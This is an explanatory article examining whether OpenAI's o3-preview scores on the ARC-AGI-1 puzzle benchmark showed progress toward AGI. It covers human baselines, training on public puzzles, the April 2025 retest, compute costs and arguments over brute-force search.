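# Did OpenAI's o3 result on ARC-AGI show progress toward AGI?

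## The test, the December 2024 scores and Chollet's claim

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of 1,000 grid puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet introduced in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. He made it to measure how well people and machines handle problems they have not prepared for. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called o3 had scored 75.7% on a set of unpublished ARC puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models earlier that year, had scored 5%.

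The announcement started an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, and Chollet defines it as a system that efficiently acquires new skills and solves new problems that nobody designed or trained it for. He called the o3 result a breakthrough but wrote in the same article that o3 was not AGI. OpenAI later released a different model under the name o3, and ARC Prize, the nonprofit that now runs the test, calls the December model o3-preview.

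### The puzzles

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the input into the output in every pair, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new input. The small example below uses a rule from Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). R is a red cell, B is a blue cell and a dot is an empty cell.

```
Demonstration 1         Demonstration 2         Test

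R . . B     . . R B     . B . .     . B . .     . . . .
. . . .  →  . . . .     . . . .  →  . R . .     B . . R  →  ?
. . . .     . . . .     . R . .     . . . .     . . . .
```

The red cell moves two places right in the first demonstration and one place up in the second, so the rule can't be "move red two places right". A rule that fits both is that red moves in a straight line towards blue until they touch. In the test grid red therefore moves two places left, so the middle row of the answer is B R . . and the other rows are empty.

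Real puzzles are larger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten colours and typically three demonstrations. The solver must build the whole answer grid, including its height and width, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally gave solvers three tries, but they now get two for each test grid. Each puzzle has its own logic, and none requires language or facts about the world. Solvers need only a sense of objects, small numbers and simple geometry, which psychologists call core knowledge and children have by about the age of four.

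Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, divide the puzzles into four sets:

- The public training set holds 400 easier puzzles, from which people and programs can learn the format.
- The public evaluation set holds 400 harder puzzles, on which developers can check their own work.
- The semi-private set holds 100 hard, unpublished puzzles for testing commercial models. These models run on their makers' servers, so the puzzles could leak.
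- The private set holds 100 hard, unpublished puzzles for the prize competition, where programs run offline.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

Chollet's puzzles grew out of his objection to measuring progress in AI by comparing machines with people at fixed tasks such as chess. Chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because learning to play well takes general ability. But a programmer can give a machine the same skill by writing in expert knowledge or supplying huge numbers of games. With enough of either, Chollet wrote, experimenters can bring a machine to any level of skill without making it any better at new things.

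He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. If two systems have the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks neither knew in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. He designed ARC to hold knowledge and practice steady. The few demonstrations limit practice, and the core-knowledge rule limits what a solver needs to know beforehand. Keeping the puzzles unpublished stops programmers from solving them and writing in the answers.

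Chollet listed among ARC's weaknesses that he had not shown a high score to predict anything outside the test. He expected a program that solved ARC at human level to be useful across a wide range of human tasks, but called this "highly speculative" and compared it with the failed hope of the 1970s that progress in chess would bring broad intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts Chollet's definition, efficient skill acquisition, as one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, warns that a test built on one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for that class.

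### The prize and the scores

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched a competition with a grand prize of $600,000 for the first team to reach 85% on the private set. The program had to get through the 100 puzzles in under 12 hours, on one graphics processor and without internet access, and the team had to publish its code. Nobody won the grand prize. MindsAI scored highest, at 55.5%, but kept its code private, so first place went to a team with 53.5%.

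o3-preview could not compete for the prize, whatever it scored. It ran on OpenAI's servers, and testing it on the private set would have meant sending the puzzles there. OpenAI had not published the model either. ARC Prize used the semi-private set instead, which has its own leaderboard and a cost limit of $10,000. The 75.7% run met that limit. The 87.5% run, with about 172 times the computing, did not. For 2025 the organisers moved the grand prize to a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, and, as *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) records, kept the 85% threshold and the offline rule. The best entry that year reached 24%, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the prize again went unclaimed.

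The table combines figures from Chollet and colleagues and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). For o1, it uses the programmer Simon Willison's transcription, in *Live blog* (2024), of the chart that OpenAI showed on its livestream.

| System | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |
| o1-preview | 18% | 21% |
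| o1, highest setting | 32% | not given |
| Jeremy Berman's entry | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| o3-preview, less computing | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| o3-preview, more computing | 87.5% | 91.5% |

Some official figures conflict. The livestream chart put o1-preview at 13%, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) had reported 18% three months earlier.

The size of the jump depends on the comparison. OpenAI's chart showed only its own o1 and o3 models, with scores rising from 32% to 87.5%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, objected that the chart left out work by others, including a group at MIT, and so exaggerated the advance over the field. The MIT program had scored 47.5% on the semi-private set and Berman's 53.6%. The cheaper o3-preview run beat Berman's score by 22 points and the expensive one by 34. However, Berman and the MIT group had built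 their systems for these puzzles, while OpenAI gave a general model a short, plain prompt, though it had included some of the public puzzles in the model's training.

A set of 100 puzzles is also small. If we treat them as a random sample, the 87.5% score has a margin of error of six or seven points either way. That is too little to explain the gap between o3-preview and o1, but enough that we can't tell whether o3-preview's underlying accuracy is above 85%.

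### What counts as human level

According to Willison's notes on the livestream, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said a model had beaten the top human result for the first time. In *AI reaches human-level performance on general intelligence test*, Bennett and Perrier (2025) gave o3's score as 85%, which they said matched the human average. Neither statement fits the published data. o3 did not score 85% on either semi-private run, and the first two people to try the private set scored 97% and 98%.

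The 85% average seems to be rounded from 83.8%, the average success rate reported in *Fast and flexible* (Johnson, Vong and colleagues, 2021). The researchers gave 95 online workers ten puzzles each from a pool of 40, with three attempts at each puzzle. All 40 came from the easier public training set, and the researchers had left out puzzles with answer grids larger than 15 by 15.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) later tested 1,729 online workers across all 800 public puzzles. With three attempts per puzzle, people averaged 76.2% on the public training set and 64.2% on the harder public evaluation set. With two attempts, the number machines get, the evaluation average was 60.2%. About a quarter of the participants on the evaluation set left puzzles unfinished, and the two-attempt average ranges from 52.4% to 65.4% depending on how their missing answers are filled in. LeGris and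 colleagues also caution that these averages describe internet workers at a particular rate of pay, and that better incentives might change them. About ten people tried each puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them.

The closest comparison is on the public evaluation set with two attempts, where o3-preview scored 82.8% and 91.5% and the average online worker scored 60.2%. Those puzzles had been on the internet for five years. o3-preview scored below the two original testers, but they worked on a different set, and Chollet and colleagues suspect that the sets are not equally hard for people. So o3-preview reached "human level" if that means the level of an average crowd worker, but probably not if it means that of a capable adult who is trying hard.

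### A step change, but not AGI

In his report for ARC Prize, Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and a "step-function increase" in what AI could do. Part of his evidence was that scores had risen only from 0% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, although developers had made their models vastly larger in between. He inferred that o3's gain came from something new rather than from more scaling.

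Chollet also had a theory of what was new about the model. He thought an ordinary language model stores millions of small procedures picked up from human text, and a prompt retrieves the one that fits. This is enough for familiar problems, but an unfamiliar puzzle requires combining old procedures into a new one. He thought o3-preview did this by searching through many chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. He admitted that this was speculation, since OpenAI had not explained how the model worked. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reported in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert disagreed about the search and thought o3 might be just one language model producing text in the usual way. If Lambert was right, Chollet's explanation of the jump in scores would need revising, but the jump itself would stand.

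The score seems to be a large part of what persuaded Chollet. In September 2024 ARC Prize had described o1 as a move from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, still within the old paradigm. By December Chollet credited "the o series", including o1, with fixing the inability to recombine knowledge.

Chollet gave more concrete reasons for denying that o3-preview was AGI. Even with the larger computing budget, it failed about 9% of the public evaluation set, including some puzzles that people find very easy. He also expected it to do much worse on ARC-AGI-2. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

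No score on a fixed test can meet that criterion, because the criterion concerns tests that nobody has written yet. A model could solve every ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and still fail the next set. In 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* restated the standard as a system that can learn like a human, and said that no such system existed yet.

### The name, and what people read into it

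Many readers went further than Chollet. Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune, in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, that some immediately asked whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Mitchell saw many people on social media predicting that such systems would soon outdo humans at most reasoning tasks. Bennett and Perrier wrote that AGI now seemed closer to many researchers. But they allowed that extra training specialised to this test might explain the result, in which case the underlying model might be little better than its predecessors.

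Brenden Lake, a professor at New York University and a co-author of both human studies, thought that the test should never have been called ARC-AGI. Marcus took up the point, arguing that passing it was at most necessary for AGI and certainly not sufficient, because the test leaves out factual accuracy, common sense and compositionality (the ability to build complex ideas from simpler ones). His claim about compositionality is debatable, since LeGris and colleagues describe the puzzles as requiring compositional rules. His other two criticisms hold, because Chollet deliberately left world knowledge out of the test.

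The organisers say they changed the name to avoid confusion with other tests called ARC, and Chollet has often repeated that the test is not an "acid test for AGI". But they had encouraged people to read more into the scores. In their report on the 2024 competition, Chollet and colleagues attributed the slow rise in scores since 2020 to a lack of progress towards AGI. Anyone who accepts that reasoning will naturally take a sudden rise in scores as a sign of progress.

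### Four premises

Getting from the December scores to a conclusion about AGI takes some or all of these premises:

1. The score reflects ability on unseen puzzles, not preparation for this test.
2. The model reached its answers by adapting to each puzzle, not by brute-force search, which means trying very many candidate solutions with little or no guidance.
3. Solving the puzzles took the abstractions they were built to test, such as "object" and "contact" in the sliding example, and not surface patterns that happen to give the right grid. *PotARCin* (2026) raises this question again for recent models, which have nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1.
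4. The ability extends beyond puzzles of this kind.

Chollet's claim of a "step change" depends on premises 1 and 2. It also depends on premise 3 if it means that o3-preview reasons abstractly, not just that it can handle new grids. The claim that the score is a sign that AGI is near depends on all four premises, and Chollet said in 2019 that he had no established evidence for premise 4.

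## Training on public puzzles and the April 2025 retest

The semi-private puzzles were unpublished when o3-preview solved them, but ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" and noted that OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set, which is 300 of the 400 easier puzzles. OpenAI gave no further details. So premise 1, that the score reflects ability on unseen puzzles and not preparation for the test, depends on how much those 300 puzzles helped.

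ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) instead gives the share as "75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, this means far more puzzles than the earlier wording did. Even if "dataset" means only the 800 public puzzles, 75% is 600, and at least 200 of those would have to come from the harder public evaluation set.

The April wording is probably imprecise. An OpenAI employee also described the training data as a subset of the public training set, and the scores fit that description better. o3-preview scored four to seven points higher on the public evaluation set than on the semi-private set. The gap was three to seven points for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and Jeremy Berman's entry. If OpenAI had trained o3-preview on hundreds of the evaluation puzzles, its gap should have been wider than theirs, at least in the cheaper run, where the scores left room for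 a wider gap.

### What OpenAI said about the training

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the subject on the livestream in a broken and partly inaudible sentence. He began with "we didn't", switched to "we target", called ARC an awesome benchmark and then said that OpenAI "didn't go do specific" something. Marcus took him to mean OpenAI had not targeted the test, and thought the remark added to the confusion.

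OpenAI's staff gave clearer answers, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected in *o3 oh my*. Rhythm Garg of OpenAI wrote that the ARC puzzles were "a tiny fraction" of o3's training data and that the company had done no additional fine-tuning for ARC on the final version. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on narrower material.) The entrepreneur Emmett Shear asked whether anyone on the team had been thinking about ARC-like problems while designing o3. Garg said no, and added that people at OpenAI saw ARC as one of many useful tests. That is hard to reconcile with Altman's "we target", unless Altman only meant that OpenAI tracks its ARC scores.

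Chollet defended OpenAI's use of the public training set to adapt the model to ARC, "which is what the public training set is for". He added that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated extra artificial puzzles to raise its score.

None of this shows how the model learned from the puzzles. It may have processed them once, along with billions of other pages, or OpenAI may have used them in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Repeated attempts would probably teach it much more about ARC than a single pass. The phrase "a tiny fraction" is also little help in judging the puzzles' effect, because a few hundred examples can matter a great deal on a narrow test if the model has seen little else in that format.

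### What the critics objected to

Marcus argued that an ordinary viewer of the livestream would have thought o3 took the test as a person would, after seeing only a few sample items. But it had trained on what he believed were hundreds of public examples, which people do not need. He quoted Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who accepted that training on a training set is normal but had hoped that a system near AGI would not need training for a specific task. Marcus had complained that OpenAI's chart left out rivals, and he made the same complaint about Chollet's, which also omitted the MIT group but did show the best competition score.

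Wolf's point is the strongest of these because it follows from Chollet's own definition. If intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skill, any measure of it has to count the 300 practice puzzles. Chollet can answer that the public training puzzles exist to expose test-takers to all the core knowledge the test requires, as *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains. A program may need another source for this knowledge, which people acquire in early childhood.

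But the puzzles can also teach a model two things a child doesn't start out knowing: how a grid looks when written as text, and what sort of rule Chollet tends to invent, since he made all 1,000 puzzles himself.

Mowshowitz thought the objection unfair. He argued in *o3 oh my* that people who want to do well on a test also practise, and that earlier record-holders had trained on far more ARC material, much of it artificial. By that comparison, o3's 300 puzzles and one-line instruction were to its credit. Mitchell's account of the 2024 competition in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* supports his factual claim, since it says winning teams had enlarged the training set. She was less happy about this, because ARC had appealed to her as a test that was supposed to require little or no training, and the competition winners had already abandoned that condition before o3.

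### Allowed, comparable and helpful are different things

OpenAI did not break any rules. Even Marcus said the test was run legitimately by its own standards, but he criticized the impression OpenAI gave.

It is fair to compare o3-preview's score with those of the specialised competition entries, and if anything the comparison is unfair to o3-preview. Comparing it with GPT-4o and o1 is less fair because, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, those models had no deliberate ARC training. The jump in score may therefore reflect both a better model and better preparation.

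Premise 1 depends on how much the preparation helped, and nobody has measured that. The scientist Adan Becerra suggested testing a version of the model without the ARC training, and Chollet publicly agreed that this would have been best. ARC Prize wrote in its December 2024 report that it had "not yet tested" such a model. A year later, it revised the report's cost figures but left that sentence unchanged.

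Some readers took the silence as evidence, reasoning that OpenAI would have published the untrained model's result if it had been nearly as good. That inference is weak if Garg is right that the puzzles were mixed into o3's general training. OpenAI may then never have had an otherwise identical model trained without them, and making one would have meant repeating part of the training.

Chollet had guessed from early data that o3 might score below 30% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz treated 30% as an actual score and argued that o3's gain on ARC-AGI-1 must therefore have come purely from the training.

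OpenAI's Nat McAleese reported that o3-preview scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where o1 had scored 78%. This is better evidence of general improvement than the gain on ARC, because training on 300 grid puzzles can't explain the higher GPQA score but could explain a good part of the ARC gain.

### The April 2025 retest

OpenAI released a model called o3 on 16 April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it on the same semi-private set. Users can set the model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high. ARC Prize published low and medium scores within a week, but at high effort the model mostly failed to return answers. By June ARC Prize also had a high-effort score, which appears in its *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

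| Released o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low, April | 41% | 1.9% |
| Medium, April | 53% | 2.9% |
| High, April | no valid score (37 of 100 puzzles returned) | no valid score (15 of 120 returned) |
| High, June | 60.8% | 6.5% |

The medium score is slightly uncertain. The model returned answers to 93 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If the model had answered all 100, it would have scored between 53% and 60%.

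The April data at the high setting were nearly useless. The model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, or about 30. Its score would have been 30% if all 63 missing answers had been wrong and 93% if all had been right. The 82% rate couldn't be applied to the missing puzzles, because ARC Prize found that answers that came back sooner were more often right and that the missing puzzles tended to be ones that models at lower settings also failed. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. It later traced the timeouts to its testing program, which waited for each answer in a single request, a method that works poorly with models that reason for a long time. The June figure of 60.8% falls near the middle of the April range and replaces it.

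These results are more favourable to premise 1 than the headlines suggested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC data, not even on the public training set. If so, a model that was not deliberately prepared for ARC scored 60.8%, compared with o1's 32%. That is about two-thirds of the way from o1's score to that of the cheaper o3-preview run. Even the medium score impressed ARC Prize, because systems that write a single chain of thought had typically stalled at around 30%. But ARC Prize warned that the released model had probably been exposed to ARC indirectly, since the puzzles and discussions of them are widely available online.

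Scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are much lower, and the paper *ARC-AGI-2* treats anything below 5% as noise. The drop doesn't show how much specialised training contributed to o3-preview's ARC-AGI-1 score, because systems fell sharply whether or not their makers had specialised them for the old puzzles. The ARChitects, the team that took first place in the 2024 competition, fell from 56.0% to 2.5% with a program built for ARC, and o3-mini fell from 34.5% to 3.0%.

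### Why the lower score settles so little

The released o3 and o3-preview share a name, but ARC Prize lists five differences, which OpenAI had confirmed or explained:

- They are different models. The Decoder adds that the released one is smaller.
- o3-preview handled only text, and the released model also takes images.
- The released model can't use as much test-time compute, meaning computing power spent while answering.
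- OpenAI trained o3-preview on ARC puzzles, but says it did not do so directly with the released model.
- OpenAI adjusted the released model for chat and other products.

Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, gave a similar explanation for the last change. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Zhou said the company had optimised the released model for speed, cost and everyday use. The testing also differed, because ARC Prize ran o3-preview with an extra setting for the number of samples (independent attempts at each puzzle).

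The released model's best score is 15 points below that of the cheaper December run. To measure how much of that gap comes from the ARC training, OpenAI would have to compare two models that differ only in that training, but several things changed between these two. A smaller model using less compute would probably score lower even with identical training data, so the training effect could be zero. It could also be larger than 15 points if one of the other changes raised the released model's score.

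The retest doesn't show that the December score was false, because one would expect the weaker model it tested to score lower anyway. ARC Prize ran the December test itself, on puzzles it had not published, but outsiders can't repeat it because OpenAI never released o3-preview.

### The charge that the result doesn't replicate

In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, Marcus (2025) treated the retest as a failed replication. He quoted Mike Knoop of ARC Prize, who said the high setting had used up more than $50,000 of testing budget and returned answers for fewer than half the tasks. Marcus concluded that none of the several models OpenAI had released with o3 in the name could reliably do what the company had shown on the livestream.

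He was right about the products. Someone who bought access to o3 in April 2025 was not getting the model from the demonstration, and the shared name made this easy to miss. But the April retest was not a replication, because nobody had access to the model used in the original test.

Some of Marcus's figures also need correcting. He gave 56% as the best stable score and attributed it to "a different model called o3-medium". ARC Prize's figure is 53%, and medium is a setting of the released o3, not a separate model. He also suggested that an MIT group led by Jacob Andreas had done better, with 61%, "if the measures are the same". They are almost certainly different, because the MIT program scored 47.5% on the semi-private set. The 61% must come from other puzzles, most likely the public evaluation set, where systems generally do better. On the semi-private puzzles, the released o3 beat the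 MIT program by about five points at medium effort and 13 at high.

Later publicly available models reached the December 2024 scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI (2026)* reports 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5% for that Anthropic model in July 2026. We can't tell from either result what o3-preview would have scored without training on the 300 public puzzles, and by then familiarity with ARC had become a problem for the test as a whole.

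### Signs that newer models know the puzzles

ARC Prize sends each puzzle to a model as rows of numbers, one per cell, with instructions that mention neither ARC nor colours. Yet when ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses when displaying the grids to people. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training included enough ARC material for it to recognise the test from the layout of the numbers alone.

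Chollet and colleagues think this has led to a new kind of overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, so keeping the test puzzles secret is a good defence. But reasoning models can adapt what they have learned to similar problems. If the secret puzzles closely resemble the public ones, heavy training on the public puzzles can raise the score even if none of the secret ones leak. They say this is now happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose, and that they can't measure how much it raises scores.

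That makes the puzzles' secrecy a weaker defense of premise 1, because o3-preview could have been well prepared for the 100 puzzles without having seen any of them. But the evidence from Gemini is about a later model from another company, and it doesn't show that o3-preview gained as much from its training.

Other companies have also trained on the public puzzles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had used only the public training set. Anthropic then corrected this, saying it had mixed the public training and evaluation sets and trained on part of the mixture, though not on the semi-private puzzles it reported scores for. The correction is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's statement that it did not train the released o3 on ARC, which outsiders cannot check.

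One way to avoid the problem is to write new puzzles. For *PotARCin*, Claas Beger, Ryan Yi and Melanie Mitchell made 50 by hand and gave them to five recent models. The three proprietary models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, produced the right grid for 84% to 89% of the public training puzzles. Accuracy was lower overall on the new puzzles. Part of the drop may be due to unfamiliarity, but the public training puzzles are the easiest in ARC, and the researchers judged their own to be harder than ARC-AGI-1 as a whole. They checked only that at least one of two or three colleagues could solve each puzzle. Measuring the effect of unfamiliarity would require a larger trial on people to match the two sets for difficulty.

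## Computing cost and the charge of brute force

A model with little ability to handle new puzzles can still get a high score if it has prepared for the test or has enough computing power to try answers until one works. Premise 2 is that o3-preview adapted to each puzzle instead of relying on this kind of brute force. People had reason to question this, because in its best run the model wrote about 57 million tokens (word fragments that language models read and write) per puzzle.

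### Six attempts and 1,024

ARC Prize tested o3-preview at two settings that OpenAI chose. The model made six independent attempts, or samples, at each puzzle in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the expensive one. Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that, as she understood it, the most frequent answer was selected. Nathan Lambert thought the same in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), partly because OpenAI had reported o1 results that used a majority vote over 64 samples.

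The token counts for the 100 semi-private puzzles show what the extra computing bought:

```
Cheaper run:       33.5 million ÷ (100 × 6)     ≈ 56,000 tokens per sample
Expensive run:     5.7 billion  ÷ (100 × 1,024) ≈ 56,000 tokens per sample
```

The expensive run made about 170 times as many attempts of the same length, which raised the score by 12 points, from 75.7% to 87.5%. On the public evaluation set, attempts averaged about 46,000 tokens in the cheaper run and 23,000 in the expensive one, so the extra computing did not go into longer attempts there either.

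If a vote chose the answer from the model's 1,024 samples, the right grid had to win that vote, and appearing once was not enough. Suppose a model produces the right grid in 30% of its samples, one particular wrong grid in 20%, and a different wrong grid in each of the rest. With six samples, the right grid wins outright only about half the time. With 1,024, it gets around 307 votes to 205 and almost never loses.

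But if the right grid turns up in 5% of samples and two wrong grids turn up in 20% each, taking more samples makes failure more certain, even with the two guesses that ARC allows. Voting helps only when the right answer is already among those the model produces most often.

The cheaper run is the better evidence on premise 2, because it made only six attempts, which is hardly an exhaustive search. It scored 75.7%, far above o1's 32%. o1 pro is a closer comparison, because it also seems to combine several parallel answers. Lambert reproduces a list by Mike Knoop of ARC Prize that puts o1 pro at about 50%. The cheaper run scored about 26 points higher, though part of that gap may come from o3-preview's training on ARC puzzles.

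### What a puzzle cost

OpenAI had not set a price for o3-preview, so ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the token count by the token price of another OpenAI model. It has used the prices of three different models, and the estimated cost per puzzle changed with each one.

| Date of estimate | Price assumed, per million tokens | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 (o1) | $20 | about $3,500 |
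| March 2025 | $600 (o1-pro) | $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 (o3-pro) | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize at first gave no cost for the expensive run, saying only that it used 172 times as much compute as the cheaper one. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) quotes $3,460 per puzzle, which is the cheaper run's cost multiplied by 172. The March figure for the expensive run follows from the token count, and press reports rounded it to $30,000. Knoop said in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* that o1-pro seemed a closer match because of how much test-time compute o3-preview used, but was "still a proxy".

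The model did the same work under all three estimates, so tokens are a better guide than dollars to how much computing it used. One row of ARC Prize's current table, for the cheaper run on the public set, also seems to still use the March price. ARC Prize originally gave the total as $6,677, and the table now lists $66,772.

The repricing changed at least one expert's view of the result. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, had pointed out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that OpenAI never showed o1 and o3 at the same cost, which made it hard to tell how much better o3 was. He thought o3 was probably more cost-effective. In April, Ord (2025) looked at the revised chart, found o3-preview barely above the trend for o1, and said he was less impressed. That conclusion depended on the o1-pro price, but the December 2025 estimate puts the cheaper run back near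 its original position on the chart, which supports his earlier view.

Ord also noticed that the 1,024-sample result had disappeared from the chart, and presumed that it had exceeded a limit of $10,000 per task. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* applies the limit to the whole run, and at the March price even the cheaper run would have exceeded it, at about $20,000. But ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* still listed the cheaper run in June 2025, at $200 per puzzle.

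ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. By the latest estimate, o3's cheaper run cost about five times that per puzzle, and the expensive run about 900 times that.

### Brute force and guided search

A brute-force program with 100 grid operations, such as "rotate" or "fill the enclosed area", could combine them into a million three-step rules and ten billion five-step rules, so trying every rule soon becomes impractical as the rules get longer. Guided search, also called heuristic search, uses a trained model to choose which candidates to try.

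Blind search does surprisingly well on ARC-AGI-1. In their report on the 2024 competition, Chollet and colleagues found that the entries in the 2020 competition had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute force. The best single entry in 2020 scored only 21%, according to Pfister and Jud, but a correct answer to any of the puzzles in that 49% is still weak evidence of adaptation.

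o3-preview's scores are too high for those puzzles to account for all of its success. If the semi-private set has the same mix, then the cheaper run solved at least 27 or so of the 51 puzzles that defeated every 2020 entry, and the expensive run at least 38. This is only a rough guide, since the two sets may differ in difficulty and a brute-force program with more computing power might solve some of the 51.

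ARC Prize's December 2024 article argued that the scores were not just the result of brute-force computing, and that nobody could have got them by spending more on GPT-4. This is probably right about the full score, but extra computing could raise older models' scores considerably. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches, lists 50% on the public evaluation set for Ryan Greenblatt's system, which used GPT-4o to write candidate programs. GPT-4o scored 9% on its own, and the cheaper o3-preview run scored 82.8%.

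### Guesses about how o3 worked

Chollet suspected that o3-preview searched through chains of thought, and he compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which looks ahead along many lines of play and uses a neural network to decide which to pursue. He supposed that a second model judged o3's partial chains and the system backed out of the bad ones. He thought this explained why one puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens.

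Lambert doubted that there was any such search and had a simpler explanation for the same number. At o1's price, $5,000 would pay for about 80 million tokens. Spread over 1,024 samples, that is about 78,000 tokens each, which a reasoning model can write in a single answer, and ARC Prize's own count gives fewer. Lambert thought people had started speculating about elaborate searches because no model could write 80 million tokens in one answer. He concluded that o3 probably had the same design as o1, with more training, and he knew of no evidence beyond hearsay that OpenAI had added tree search.

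OpenAI's Nat McAleese described o3 much as Lambert did. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *o3 oh my*, McAleese called o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and said that o3 came from scaling up that training. The equal length of the samples also fits plain repeated sampling. The model could still be searching in a looser sense, by proposing a rule, finding that it fails and trying another within one chain of thought. In April 2025 ARC Prize still described its own ideas about the released o3's methods as speculative.

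Mitchell first wrote on social media that solving the puzzles "by brute-force compute" defeated their purpose, referring to the thousand or so samples used per puzzle. She soon withdrew the term, because the language model generates each chain of thought intelligently, and proposed "heuristic search" instead. She still objected to the amount of computing. Chollet had suggested that an intelligent system should solve new tasks without using vast resources, and she thought this important.

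Ord illustrated that complaint by calculating that o3-preview wrote about 137 pages per attempt in the expensive run, which added up to 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. His ten-year-old could solve such puzzles in about four minutes. He granted that the model had done something, but said it was "not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

The comparison is a fair measure of waste, since even the cheaper run comes to about 820 pages per puzzle. But a wasteful system can still be guided, and most of those 43 million words came from repeating the attempt to get a more reliable vote.

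Ord's essay gave a more technical reason to suspect brute force. He wrote that having to multiply the computing for each further gain is the "characteristic signature of brute force", and o3-preview needed 170 times as much computing to gain its last 12 points. But he added that refined methods sometimes scale the same way, so this pattern alone can't show whether a system used brute force. He guessed that o1, at least, did better than brute force.

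### Pfister and Jud's argument

Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud of the Lab42 AI institute in Davos, which ran earlier ARC competitions, offer the most developed version of the charge. Their argument goes like this:

1. Every ARC rule combines items of core knowledge, and a small, fixed stock of operations can represent all of that knowledge.
2. A solver therefore never has to work out what kind of problem it faces, which is often the hardest part of a real problem. It only has to find the right combination.
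3. It can check any candidate rule on the demonstrations before answering, so it can try as many as its computing power allows.
4. Few real problems permit this. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driving mistake can cause a serious accident. Simulation helps only where people already understand the situation well enough to simulate it.
5. o3 got its score by trying huge numbers of combinations of predefined operations, so the score reflects knowledge and computing power, and this method can't be the basis for AGI.

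The first three steps describe a real weakness of the test, and the 2020 results support them for about half the puzzles. The first step is less certain, though. Pfister and Jud themselves point out that Chollet's list of core knowledge leaves out logical operations that some puzzles need, and that nobody has settled which derived concepts count. A programmer who writes a set of operations after seeing the visible puzzles can't be sure it will cover the hidden ones.

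The argument's fifth step needs evidence about o3, and there is very little. Pfister and Jud rely on Chollet's remark that the search explores an enormous number of paths, but Chollet presented this as speculation. Nothing OpenAI has said suggests it gave the model a stock of grid operations.

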